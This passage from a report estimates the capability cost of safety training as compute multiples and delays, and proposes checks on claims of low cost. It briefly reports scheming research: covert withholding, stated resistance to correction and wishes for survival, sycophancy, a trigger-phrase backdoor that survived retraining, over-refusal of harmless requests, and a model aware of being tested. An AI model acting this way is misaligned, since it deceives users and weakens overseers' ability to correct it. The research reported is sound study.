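| DirectRefusal, Huang and colleagues | cost above 4.6 | cost above 4.6 | not tested |
| DirectRefusal, Xie and colleagues | cost above 4.6 | cost above 4.6 | cost above 4.6 |
| SafeChain, Huang and colleagues | cost 1.7 | cost 1.8 | not tested |

Fine-tuning may also contribute to the gap between the two sizes, since both models learned to reason from it and the larger one may have learned more. Xie and colleagues also limited each model to 5,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer combined. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the Qwen model it came from scored 57.4%. The token limit may explain this drop, since the model is unlikely to have lost half its knowledge. Under such a limit, a safety step that changes the length of a model's reasoning will change its score even if its ability stays the same.

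The scores are also noisy. DirectRefusal reduced the MATH500 score to 48.8% in one team's run and 74.4% in the other's, with much the same training settings. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model Huang and colleagues used scored from 62% to 76% on GPQA and from 60% to 80% on AIME in repeated tests. Huang and colleagues measured a GPQA score of 55.6% for that model before any safety training, lower than in any of those tests. Differences in how researchers run a test can therefore change a score by more than the whole loss from SafeChain.

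MATH500 is much steadier. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), the score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model varied by about 0.3 points between runs on MATH500 and by 6.3 on AIME. But the best models have almost reached the top of the test, as scores collected in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) show for four sizes of the same series:

| Parameters | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
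|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 83.9 | 28.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 55.5 |
| 14 billion | 93.9 | 69.7 |
| 32 billion | 94.3 | 72.6 |

If compute is proportional to size, a one-point loss on MATH500 has a cost multiple of about 3.3 for the largest model and 1.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Even in this series, the models differ in more than size, because the two smallest started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics.

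Outsiders usually can't convert benchmark scores into a compute multiple for proprietary models. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before answering. As with GPT-4, OpenAI hasn't published the training compute or a size series, so benchmark scores can show whether the anti-scheming training lowered capability, but not the equivalent compute multiple.

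### Rewriting the safety data

Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain did so little damage to the DeepSeek model because a related DeepSeek model had generated the data, and training on text that resembles a model's own output might disrupt the model less. Xie and colleagues tested this by having s1.1 rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training it on them. They kept the original passage if the rewrite was too long or included commentary on the task.

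With the rewritten DirectRefusal data, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on GPQA instead of 35.4%, and 88.3% on GSM8K instead of 58.1%. The cost multiple fell from above 4.6 to 2.7 on GPQA, 2.8 on MATH500 and 2.0 on GSM8K. The share of safe answers fell from 97.0% to 93.9%.

The best result combined rewriting with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that works on a compressed copy of the model. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers from 38.3% to 98.7%. The model's average reasoning score was 59.2%, compared with 57.8% before safety training, a multiple of about 1. It is unclear how much of this success came from rewriting, because the control run, which used QLoRA on the original data, seems to have taught the model almost nothing. Five of its eight test scores stayed exactly the same, including three of the four for safety.

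Using fewer examples may also help. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised the share of safe answers to 89.3%, compared with 99.5% for the full 1,000. In a separate experiment, going from 100 to 600 examples reduced reasoning accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. But ten examples still made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. *SAVeR²* instead uses reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, after a short supervised warm-up, and selects training prompts of moderate difficulty.

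### Averaging weights and projecting updates

An older remedy needs no new data. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, averaged each parameter of a model before RLHF with the same parameter afterwards:

averaged model = (1 − α) × model before RLHF + α × model after RLHF

They recommend an α of 0.2, which keeps a fifth of the change that RLHF made. On a 3-billion-parameter model, averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and lost ability than nearly every other method they tried. Mixing in pretraining text, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, performed worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data.

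A refined version uses a different α for each third of the model's layers. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, it raised the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. GPT-4 also preferred the answers slightly more often. Lin and colleagues note that averaging reduces the tax but does not eliminate it.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tests a method that acts during safety training. Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction that most quickly improves its safety score, and this may also disturb other abilities. The method removes the part of the step most likely to do so:

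1. The training program takes small sets of general questions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and works out which parameter changes would most affect the model's performance on each.
2. It works out the step that safety training would normally take.
3. It subtracts the part of that step that lies along the directions from the first stage, and applies what is left.
4. It recalculates the general directions every few steps, because they shift as the model changes.

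The guarantee holds only for small steps and for the abilities the researchers chose to protect. In one test, the model scored 1.9% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when they protected only helpfulness, and 3.2% when they protected only truthfulness.

The researchers tested ordinary chat models, not reasoning models, but they included several sizes of Qwen, so their results can be converted into training compute. The table shows Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters after supervised safety training. StrongREJECT measures resistance to harmful requests, and IFEval measures how well a model follows checkable instructions. The compute multiples use the 3-billion-parameter model, except for the two lowest IFEval scores, which use the 0.5-billion-parameter model. They again assume that all sizes were trained on the same amount of text.

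| Safety training | StrongREJECT | IFEval | MMLU | Cost, IFEval | Cost, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 90.5 | 57.3 | 72.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| With weight averaging | 66.7 | 61.7 | 72.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| With LoRA | 95.5 | 51.4 | 71.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| With general data mixed in | 70.4 | 53.4 | 69.9 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| With projection | 87.4 | 63.0 | 73.2 | 1.1 | 1.03 |

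Weight averaging and projection both remove most of the performance loss from safety fine-tuning, and their IFEval scores differ by only seven prompts out of 541. However, projection kept 93% of the safety improvement on StrongREJECT, while averaging kept only about half.

Projection worked less well when the researchers followed supervised training with DPO. It reduced the drop in IFEval score from 2.7 to 1.03 but increased the drop in MMLU score from 1.15 to 1.35.

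Projection adds little direct compute. With projection, safety training took 2 hours 56 minutes instead of 1 hour 49 minutes, while mixing in general data took over four hours.

### The tax as an angle

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a mathematical account of why these remedies might work. It assumes that a model represents safety and each of its abilities as directions in its internal activity. The tax rate depends on how far the safety direction overlaps with the space that the abilities span:

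tax rate = (length of the safety direction's projection onto the ability space)²

The safety direction has length 1, so the rate ranges from 0, where safety is independent of every ability, to 1, where any gain in safety changes some ability. With a single ability at 60° to safety, the rate is cos²(60°) = 0.25. The largest safety gain that leaves the ability unchanged is then √(1 − 0.25), or about 87%, of the largest gain possible without that restriction.

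Methods that project safety updates away from abilities are designed to stay within this free portion. Weight averaging moves in a straight line between the two models. In Young's theory the best possible trade-off is a curve, so averaging is good but not optimal.

The theory also divides the tax into two parts. One comes from abilities that truly overlap with safety and remains at any scale. The other arises because a model with limited room has to store unrelated things in overlapping directions. This second part shrinks as the model gets wider, provided the number of abilities doesn't grow as fast. Measuring the tax on each task at several model widths would show which part is larger.

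Young reports no such measurements, and says the theory's agreement with earlier experiments isn't evidence for it. The LoRA results above are a reason for caution about the theory. Young calculates that a typical small LoRA update should disturb an average ability by about 0.2% if abilities point in random directions, but in the Qwen experiment, LoRA nearly doubled the loss on IFEval.

Converting a tax rate into a compute multiple also requires knowing how far safety training moves the model, how much that movement lowers its scores, and how those scores rise with compute.

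### Is pretraining compute the right price?

Arguably, the loss should be expressed in pretraining compute, because users get the model that the developer releases, even if a better recipe exists. After DirectRefusal training, s1.1 answers science questions about as well as a model with less than a quarter of the pretraining compute. The remedies are also incomplete, since at 32 billion parameters, rewriting the data still left a loss equivalent to cutting pretraining compute by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

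The other answer is to value a loss at no more than the smallest amount of compute that would avoid it. DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight H200 chips. A developer who noticed the damage would rewrite 1,000 examples and retrain rather than pretrain a model with 4.6 times the compute. More pretraining would not fix the cause either, since the 32-billion-parameter model lost over 20 points on average from the same data. If the model's reasoning is simply shorter, it is more natural to measure the loss in the compute used to answer.

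The second answer is more convincing for DirectRefusal, but only if the repair preserves safety. Repeating the reasoning training might not, because that training raised the rate of harmful answers from 17% to 60%. A fair estimate of the compute required would combine the direct compute of the best remedy that keeps the safety gain with the compute multiple for any remaining loss. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with projection, that is at most a few extra GPU-hours and a compute multiple of about 1.1 on IFEval.

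### Direct compute, stage by stage

Few developers publish the compute used in each stage of post-training. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) does so for a model that Thomson Reuters built from Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-397B. The company and Imperial College London first changed how Qwen answers politically contested questions, to match a written constitution, and called the resulting intermediate model Snowdon. They edited the weights to suppress a direction associated with the unwanted answers, placing the change where it should least affect other predictions, and then applied DPO.

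| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Value re-alignment (Snowdon) | 5.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.1% |
| Continued pretraining | 2.5 × 10²³ | 54% |
| DPO, two stages | 5.4 × 10²¹ | 1.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, two stages | 2.0 × 10²³ | 44% |

The main run, the last three stages, used 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Re-alignment took about 210 GPU-hours, which is probably an even smaller share of Qwen's original pretraining compute than of the main run's. The model uses 17 billion parameters for each token, so every trillion tokens of pretraining would take about 10²³ FLOP. If Qwen was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, re-alignment would equal 0.05% of its pretraining compute.

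These figures may leave out most of the compute used to find the right edit. The compute table has a single entry for an "abliteration trial", but the search described elsewhere in the report ran 201 trials. If the entry covers one trial and the large model also needed 201, re-alignment would have used about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, or 2.4% of the main run. The reinforcement learning also included rewards for following the constitution, which the table doesn't separate from the rewards for legal research and other skills.

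Thomson Reuters reports that re-alignment kept the average of 18 capability benchmarks within a point of its starting value in tests with reasoning switched off. A separate set of results, with reasoning on, has a similar average but much larger changes on individual tests.

| Test, reasoning on | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 |
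| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 78.4 |
| Legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 56.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 |

The 14-point drop on legal agent tasks would be a serious loss for a company that sells legal software. But training on contested political questions is unlikely to have improved how the model handles long documents by 22 points, so some of these differences may come from problems in the testing. The smaller Snowdon model, made from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, gained two points on the same legal agent tasks. The two Qwen models come from different generations, so their difference in size can't be used to convert either change into compute.

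## Setting the multiples side by side

The table below collects the main compute multiples from the earlier sections. "Measured" means the researchers who tested the method also trained baseline models of several sizes and calculated the compute difference themselves. "Interpolated" multiples come from a line between published scores at two or more model sizes. "Bounded" means the scores show only a limit. The two "not converted" results had almost equal scores before and after training, but no usable scaling curve. The last four rows measure knowledge that the developers wanted to remove, so a large loss of it is a success.

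| Intervention | Year | Model size | Measure | Multiple | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (InstructGPT) | 2022 | 1.3B | Human preference | gain above 130 | Bracketing | Bounded |
| RLHF (InstructGPT) | 2022 | 175B | HellaSwag | gain 2.3 | Log-linear | Interpolated |
| RLHF (InstructGPT) | 2022 | 175B | DROP | cost 3.4 | Log-linear | Interpolated |
| RLHF (InstructGPT) | 2022 | 175B | French to English | cost 10 | Log-linear | Interpolated |
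| RLHF without pretraining text (OpenAI) | 2022 | 175B | French to English | cost above 130 | Bracketing | Bounded |
| Context distillation (Anthropic) | 2021 | 13B | Human preference | cost 1.5 | Elo per doubling | Interpolated |
| Context distillation (Anthropic) | 2021 | 52B | Human preference | cost 3 | Elo per doubling | Interpolated |
| RLHF (Anthropic) | 2022 | 52B | Seven benchmarks, with examples | about 1 | None | Not converted |
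| RLHF (GPT-4) | 2023 | Unpublished | Exam average | about 1 | None | Not converted |
| Conditional training | 2023 | 124M | GLUE, toxicity models | cost 1.04 to 2.3 | Diminishing returns | Bounded, with assumptions |
| Selective gradient masking | 2025 | 254M | General knowledge | cost 1.05 | Loss matching | Measured |
| Selective gradient masking | 2025 | 254M | Neighbouring sciences | cost 1.6 | Loss matching | Measured |
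| Weak biology filter | 2025 | 254M | General knowledge | gain 1.10 | Loss matching | Measured |
| Weak biology filter | 2025 | 254M | Neighbouring sciences | cost 1.08 | Loss matching | Measured |
| DirectRefusal | 2025 | 32B | GPQA | cost above 4.6 | Bracketing | Bounded |
| SafeChain | 2025 | 32B | GPQA | cost 1.7 | Log-linear | Interpolated |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 2026 | 32B | GPQA | cost 2.7 | Log-linear | Interpolated |
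| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 2026 | 7B | IFEval | cost 1.9 | Log-linear | Interpolated |
| Safety fine-tuning with projection | 2026 | 7B | IFEval | cost 1.1 | Log-linear | Interpolated |
| Medical token removal | 2026 | 1.8B | Medicine (forget domain) | cost above 7,000 | Loss matching | Measured, perhaps extrapolated |
| Medical document filter | 2026 | 1.8B | Medicine (forget domain) | cost 30 | Loss matching | Measured |
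| Selective gradient masking | 2025 | 254M | Biology (forget domain) | cost 100 | Loss matching | Measured, extrapolated |
| Weak biology filter | 2025 | 254M | Biology (forget domain) | cost 20 | Loss matching | Measured |

Constitutional AI has no row because its paper gives no before-and-after capability scores. Toxicity filtering, rewritten web pages, *Deep Ignorance* and the documents about well-behaved AI are missing because the researchers in each case tested only one model size.

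The multiples also leave out direct compute. This matters most for medical token removal, where building and running the classifier added about 20% to the training compute of the 1.8-billion-parameter model. Even if the filter didn't reduce performance on other subjects, the total compute multiple at that size would be about 1.2.

### Reading the table

The same training procedure gave InstructGPT a gain equivalent to more than 130 times the training compute on human preference and a tenfold loss on translation. RLHF trained the model directly for human preference, which had improved slowly as GPT-3 grew, but the reward model hardly covered translation. Anthropic's RLHF was similar but has a multiple of about 1, because its seven benchmarks measure other abilities and the base model had examples in its prompt.

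The conversion methods also tend to produce numbers of different sizes, because bracketing can show only large differences, while loss matching can detect differences of a few percent. All the measured multiples come from changes to pretraining in models with at most 1.8 billion parameters. The table's figures for larger models and for post-training are interpolations or bounds.

Researchers have good reasons to publish comparisons between model sizes, since readers understand them at once, they need no scaling curve, and the researchers can choose which models to compare. If OpenAI had compared its smallest InstructGPT only with the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, the same preference results would have given a gain above 5 instead of above 130. The larger bound is more informative, but researchers would probably leave out such a comparison if their method couldn't beat a much larger model.

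Researchers usually report losses in benchmark points, often averaged over several tests. An average can hide a large loss on a single test. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining, the average score fell by 4 points, but the score on ARC Easy fell by 11.

Multiples for different abilities shouldn't be multiplied together. InstructGPT's gain of 130 and loss of 10 don't combine into a gain of 13, because no ability improved by that amount.

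Multiplying gains is more reasonable when researchers have tested both changes together on the same benchmarks. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, the newer text gave a gain of 12.0× and the newer recipes 3.7×. The two hardly interacted, so their combined gain was roughly 44× (12.0 × 3.7).

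Alignment papers rarely test techniques in combination. A developer that filters its pretraining data and then fine-tunes for safety should compare the finished model with one that had neither step. A technique's effect can also depend on model scale. Davidson and colleagues note that chain-of-thought prompting typically helps larger models more, but they didn't try to estimate such effects.

### Does the cost shrink with scale?

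If the alignment tax falls as models grow, results from small models overstate it for large ones. Canale reviewed how published safety results change with model size and listed no finding that the tax increases with size. The evidence that it shrinks comes mainly from Anthropic's early work, in which RLHF and prompting did less harm to the larger models. The RLHF and prompting results come from the same series of models, so they are not independent.

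The InstructGPT multiples suggest the opposite, because the performance losses on DROP and translation, measured in training compute, were larger at 175 billion parameters than at 6 billion. But these are rough estimates from only two model sizes, and the published evidence doesn't settle the question.

Canale proposes a way to study it. The "burden" of alignment is the amount of some resource needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target. Researchers can measure it by counting the failures they have to correct, by the training effort needed, or by the capability lost, expressed "as the training compute the drop is worth". The last of these is the cost that the table's multiples describe, but at a fixed level of safety. Canale found no earlier paper that measured burden directly across model sizes, and assumes that it follows a power law:

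burden = a × N^α

If models of every size train on the same amount of text, pretraining compute grows in proportion to model size, N. The ratio of alignment compute to pretraining compute therefore falls as N grows if α is below 1, and rises if α is above 1.

Canale's own experiments measured training effort. The main one used seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Canale registered the analysis plan before running it. Each model trained on more and more corrective examples until it reached a target, such as answering at most 10% of questions falsely. "Stated dispositions" are answers that express a wish for power, wealth or survival, or a resistance to correction. Sycophancy means agreeing with whatever view the user states.

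| Problem corrected | Exponent α | Plausible range | Compute needed at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3.0 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 7.8 times |

By the rule Canale set in advance, the first two problems took relatively less training to correct as models grew, while the trends for sycophancy and a planted backdoor were undetermined. The backdoor was a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase. When the trainer knew the trigger, between 128 and 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size tested. When the trainer didn't know it, the backdoor remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes.

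In a separate analysis of public data, Canale found an exponent of 0.60 for making small text classifiers resist attacks. The compute needed, as a share of pretraining compute, fell from about 0.3% for the smallest classifier to 0.03% for the largest.

These exponents describe the effort needed to reach a safety target, not the capability lost. Canale only required each model's MMLU score to stay within two points of its starting value. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the table, a two-point drop would be equivalent to training with about 1.3 times less compute. A model could therefore meet the target with little effort and still lose a noticeable amount of capability. The results suggest that the smallest model loses more capability than the larger ones. The 0.5-billion-parameter model lost capability during correction, and it met the target within the MMLU limit in only one of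 its six runs on false answers and dispositions.

Even as measures of effort, the two low exponents may not hold for larger models. In exploratory fits to the models with at least 7 billion parameters, they rose to 0.63 and 0.59, and estimates at 72 billion parameters were close to 1. Large models also started with fewer false answers to correct (12% of answers for the largest model, compared with 53% for the smallest). When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own rate, the exponent for false answers rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

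Exponents can rise like this when the effort has parts that grow at different rates. Suppose one part takes 9 units at every model size, and another takes 1 unit for a small model and grows in proportion to size. The total is 10 units for the small model, 19 for a model ten times larger and 109 for one a hundred times larger. The exponent is about 0.28 over the first tenfold increase and 0.76 over the second, so a fit to the two smaller models would badly underestimate the effort for the largest.

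Multiples measured on small models also call for caution, because they may change with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate how a technique's value can depend on scale, with a gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. An alignment method's compute multiple could change just as much, in either direction.

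A little evidence comes from much stronger models, though it concerns behaviour. Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through post-training together. As the base models got larger, the score for misaligned behaviour in automated tests fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, which may have lowered its score. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

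### From multiples to months

How long a delay a cost multiple causes depends on how fast algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the time it takes for progress to make up for a cost multiple of m is:

delay in months = 12 × ln m / ln 6

If progress is a factor of 6 per year, a method that needs 3 times the training compute sets a developer back by 12 × ln 3 / ln 6, or about 7 months. For a different rate of progress, the yearly factor replaces the 6.

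| Cost multiple | 1.9-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 36-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 28 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| 1.33 | 5 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 3 | 21 months | 7 months | 4 months |

The slowest rate comes from Patel and Han, whose 44-fold combined gain over six years averages about 1.9-fold a year. They studied only pretraining, using public recipes and very small models, and warn that better data may matter less for large models. They also think new model designs helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP would miss. Their rate is therefore probably too low for frontier developers.

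The fastest rate, 36-fold a year, represents progress twice as fast as the sixfold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated. It would fit two years of sixfold progress (6 × 6) into one, which would halve every delay. Doubling the yearly factor from 6 to 12 would shorten the delays by only 28%.

AI progress has sped up by some measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. But developers can also improve both measures by using more compute, so neither gives a new rate of algorithmic progress alone. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares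 Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that capability scores had not accelerated as much as loss.

If the compute multiple stays the same as models grow, the delay does not build up. A developer with a multiple of 1.05 would stay about 10 days behind where it would otherwise have been, even after several generations of models. If the multiple rises with scale, the delay grows too.

The conversion also assumes that the lost ability improves as fast as general capability. Ho and colleagues' scale leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so their rate fits a loss on GPQA better than a loss on translation. The rate doesn't fit the forget domain, because better algorithms can't be relied on to restore knowledge that a filter removed.

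### What fast algorithmic progress does to the unit

Kaplan's post says that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities, which makes total training compute a much poorer guide to a model's ability than pretraining loss. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN notes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, counting reinforcement learning. A reply points out that the largest models could be exceptions.

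机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a problem for laws such as California's SB 53, which uses that threshold to define a frontier model.

Algorithmic progress is less of a problem for the multiples in the table, because each one compares models trained with much the same recipe. If a new algorithm cuts training compute sixfold for both the aligned model and its baseline, a multiple of 1.05 stays at 1.05. The extra compute falls from 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (5% of 6 × 10²⁵) to 5 × 10²³ FLOP (5% of 10²⁵). The multiple changes only if the new algorithm also changes how quickly performance improves with compute, or how much the alignment step harms the model.

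Fast algorithmic progress rules out comparisons between models from different years. An aligned model from 2026 might easily beat a 2022 model that used 130 times its compute. Most of that advantage could come from better data and algorithms, so the comparison would be weak evidence about the effect of alignment.

Reinforcement learning poses a harder problem for multiples based on loss. Anthropic scores models on its own version of Epoch AI's capability index. The scores below are the ones 机器之心 reports. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so losses are comparable only within each company.

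| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models have the same loss but differ by more than 10 points in capability. o3 has a higher loss than GPT-4.5 but is 12 points higher in capability. A safety step that damaged what a model learned in reinforcement learning could therefore leave pretraining loss unchanged, and loss matching would give a multiple of 1.

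Loss matching can also overstate how much extra training compute an alignment method needs. Kaplan argues that a developer could raise pretraining loss without weakening the finished model, for example by changing the learning rate near the end of training or by adding another training objective. Some alignment methods add objectives too, and part of the resulting rise in loss might disappear after reinforcement learning.

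Compute is still a useful unit for budgeting. Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but developers use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. If a pretraining run used a tenth of a developer's compute for the year, increasing that run's compute by 5% would add only 0.5% to the year's total.

### Checking a claim of low cost

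Anyone shown a new alignment method that supposedly costs little can ask its developers for the following:

1. **A matching baseline.** This is a model with the same training apart from the alignment step, including any mathematics, code or synthetic text that came with it. Both models should be tested with and without examples in the prompt.
2. **A baseline trained with less compute.** If the cost is below 2, the aligned model should beat a baseline trained with half the compute. For a claimed cost below 1.1, the baseline should have about 90% of the compute. Three or more sizes would give a scaling curve.
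3. **Every test score, not just the average.** The tests should include abilities close to what the method changes, such as chemistry for a biology filter, and ones that earlier methods damaged, such as translation.
4. **The variation between repeated runs.** If scores vary by 2 points and ten times the compute adds 10 points, the test can't reliably detect a cost below 10^(2/10), or about 1.6.
5. **Scores for the finished model.** A method that changes pretraining needs tests after reinforcement learning as well as a comparison of losses. For reasoning models, the developers should also report the length of the answers and the token limit.
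6. **Safety results for the same version of the model.** These should include how often it refuses harmless requests, and whether the safety gain survives later training.
7. **All the direct compute.** The total should cover classifiers, generated data and unsuccessful trials. Testing can be a large share too. For Canale's models with 3 billion or more parameters, it took between 45% and 71% of the GPU time.
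8. **Results at several sizes, if the developers say the cost shrinks with scale.** Canale recommends at least five sizes spanning a hundredfold range, with the same data and alignment procedure at each, and reporting the change between neighbouring sizes as well as the overall trend.
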